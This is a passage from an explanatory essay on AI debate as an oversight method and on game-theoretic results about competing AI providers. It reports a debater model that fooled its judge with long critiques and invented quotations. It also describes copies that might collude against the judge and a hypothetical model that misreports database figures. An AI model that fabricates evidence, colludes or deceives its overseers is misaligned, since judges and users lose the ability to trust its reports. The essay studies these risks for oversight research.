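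Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early runs, he won almost every debate by writing at length, until the experimenters limited his critiques to 150 words. Against a weaker judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution and accused her of misreading the problem. Alice could easily have refuted these lies by pointing to her solution in the transcript, but she had no turn to reply. When the experimenters gave her a turn, the judge's verdicts became more reliable.

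Bob also needs to be persuasive when he is right. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train him. He learned to recognise wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of what he knew.

A danger of using copies of one model is that they may find it easy to cooperate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the same work, that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Two models that were already somewhat misaligned could collude to deceive the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to start debate training before a model is likely to do this.

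### When the copies know different things

Two copies of a model stop having the same information as soon as they read different text. Suppose one copy, Alice, can search a hospital's database and the other, Bob, can't. Alice reports that 12 of 400 patients had a certain side effect, when the true number is 60. Bob has the same weights as Alice, but they don't contain the number, so he can't check her claim, just as the rival supplier couldn't.

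Cross-examination may not catch her. A copy of Alice saved just after the search knows the true number, but if she had already decided to lie by then, the copy can tell the same lie. Bob's best hope is to ask for details she hasn't prepared, such as how the 12 patients divide by age, and look for numbers that don't add up.

The developer can do better by having the database write its output to a log that both debaters and the judge can read. The output is then like a pixel in the digit game, which a player can choose to reveal but can't fake. If the log records every search, Bob can also see whether Alice ran twenty searches and mentioned only the most favourable one. Keeping such a log is easy when the developer runs the tools. If an outside company runs the database and won't give Bob access or sign its output, the information stays private.

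The developer can also share private preparation. If Alice spends a week on a calculation before the debate, the developer can give Bob her notes, her code and the program's saved states. Bob then doesn't have to start from scratch, but checking her work still has to be worth the computing time.

The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues included a mild form of private preparation. Each debater reasoned at length before speaking, in a chain of thought that neither its opponent nor the judge could see. Debate still helped, but Bob had the whole problem and could rework it himself, so the result is little evidence about calculations that he couldn't repeat in the time available. The experiment also shows that two debaters with identical weights don't have access to each other's reasoning unless the developer chooses to share it.

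### Models from rival companies

The reply is weakest when the debaters come from different companies. Each debater then has its own training data and possibly its own tools, and neither company is likely to show the other its model's activations. The judge could still question saved copies of the debaters, since any program can be restored to an earlier state. But Bob can't predict how a competitor's model will answer, so the theoretical gain from cross-examination no longer holds, and he has to look for contradictions one question at a time, as a lawyer does.

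Competition might still help the user in other ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI models whose goals all differ somewhat from the user's. In its example, a doctor asks several models about treatments. Each model prefers good treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. These biases can offset each other, so the average of the models' goals can match the doctor's goal even though no single model's does.

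Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the values that the models' providers place on each possible outcome, and let u be the user's value. The result assumes that some weighted average of the providers' values, plus a constant, is within ε of u for every action and every state of the world. If the user could learn the best action from a single perfectly aligned model, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse with the misaligned models.

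For the proof, suppose the doctor's outcomes are worth 0.6 on average and would be worth 0.8 if some provider revealed everything. With two equally weighted providers and ε at zero, a gain of 0.2 for the doctor means an average gain of 0.2 for the providers. At least one of them would therefore gain by revealing everything, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

This argument works only if the result is the same whichever provider reveals the information. That is true in the model of Collina and colleagues, because all the providers see the same facts and any one of them could tell the user everything that matters. Now suppose that only provider 1 has the trial results for its sponsor's drug, and they are bad. If the results were revealed, provider 2 would gain 0.5 and provider 1 would lose 0.1. The average gain is still 0.2, but only provider 1 can tell the doctor about the results,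 and it doesn't want to. The same problem arose with the suppliers' test reports in the example based on Milgrom and Roberts.

The result also doesn't cover an ordinary debate, even when the debaters share the same facts. When one debater's win is the other's loss, any weighted average of their payoffs either stays constant or rises with one debater's wins, so it can't match the goal of a judge who wants whichever side is right to win. Collina and colleagues instead assume providers who care about what the user does. In a related result, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that providers competing for each user separately have to reveal full information to win the user.

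*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) analyses the harder case, in which each of two sellers sees only the quality of its own product. The buyer gains from a good product, loses the same amount from a bad one, and can refuse both. Each seller publicly commits to a rule for reporting its product's quality before learning that quality. Whether honest rules form an equilibrium depends on the buyer's initial beliefs.

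Suppose each product is good with probability 0.4, independently of the other. If both sellers report honestly, each makes the sale 32% of the time. One of them could instead report "good" whenever its product is good and two thirds of the time when it is bad. Its "good" reports would then be right half the time, which is just enough to persuade a buyer who has no better offer. That seller would make the sale 48% of the time, so honest reporting by both sellers isn't an equilibrium.

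The buyer can change this by committing to a rule before the sellers choose theirs. Teja and colleagues prove that for any starting beliefs, there is a purchasing rule that makes honest reporting an equilibrium and gives the buyer the highest possible payoff. In this example, the buyer could announce that it will buy only from a seller whose "good" reports are always right. A seller would then gain nothing by exaggerating, and the buyer would get a good product 64% of the time, the most possible.

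This works without either seller checking the other, but the buyer must know each seller's reporting rule, and the sellers must stick to it after they see the facts. No such rule binds the supplier with the baby unicorns. An AI company comes somewhat closer, because it fixes a model's weights before the model receives a particular user's question, and Collina and colleagues treat this as a commitment. The user still has to learn from experience how honest the model is. That is feasible for claims about code, which the user can run, but much harder for claims the user can never check.
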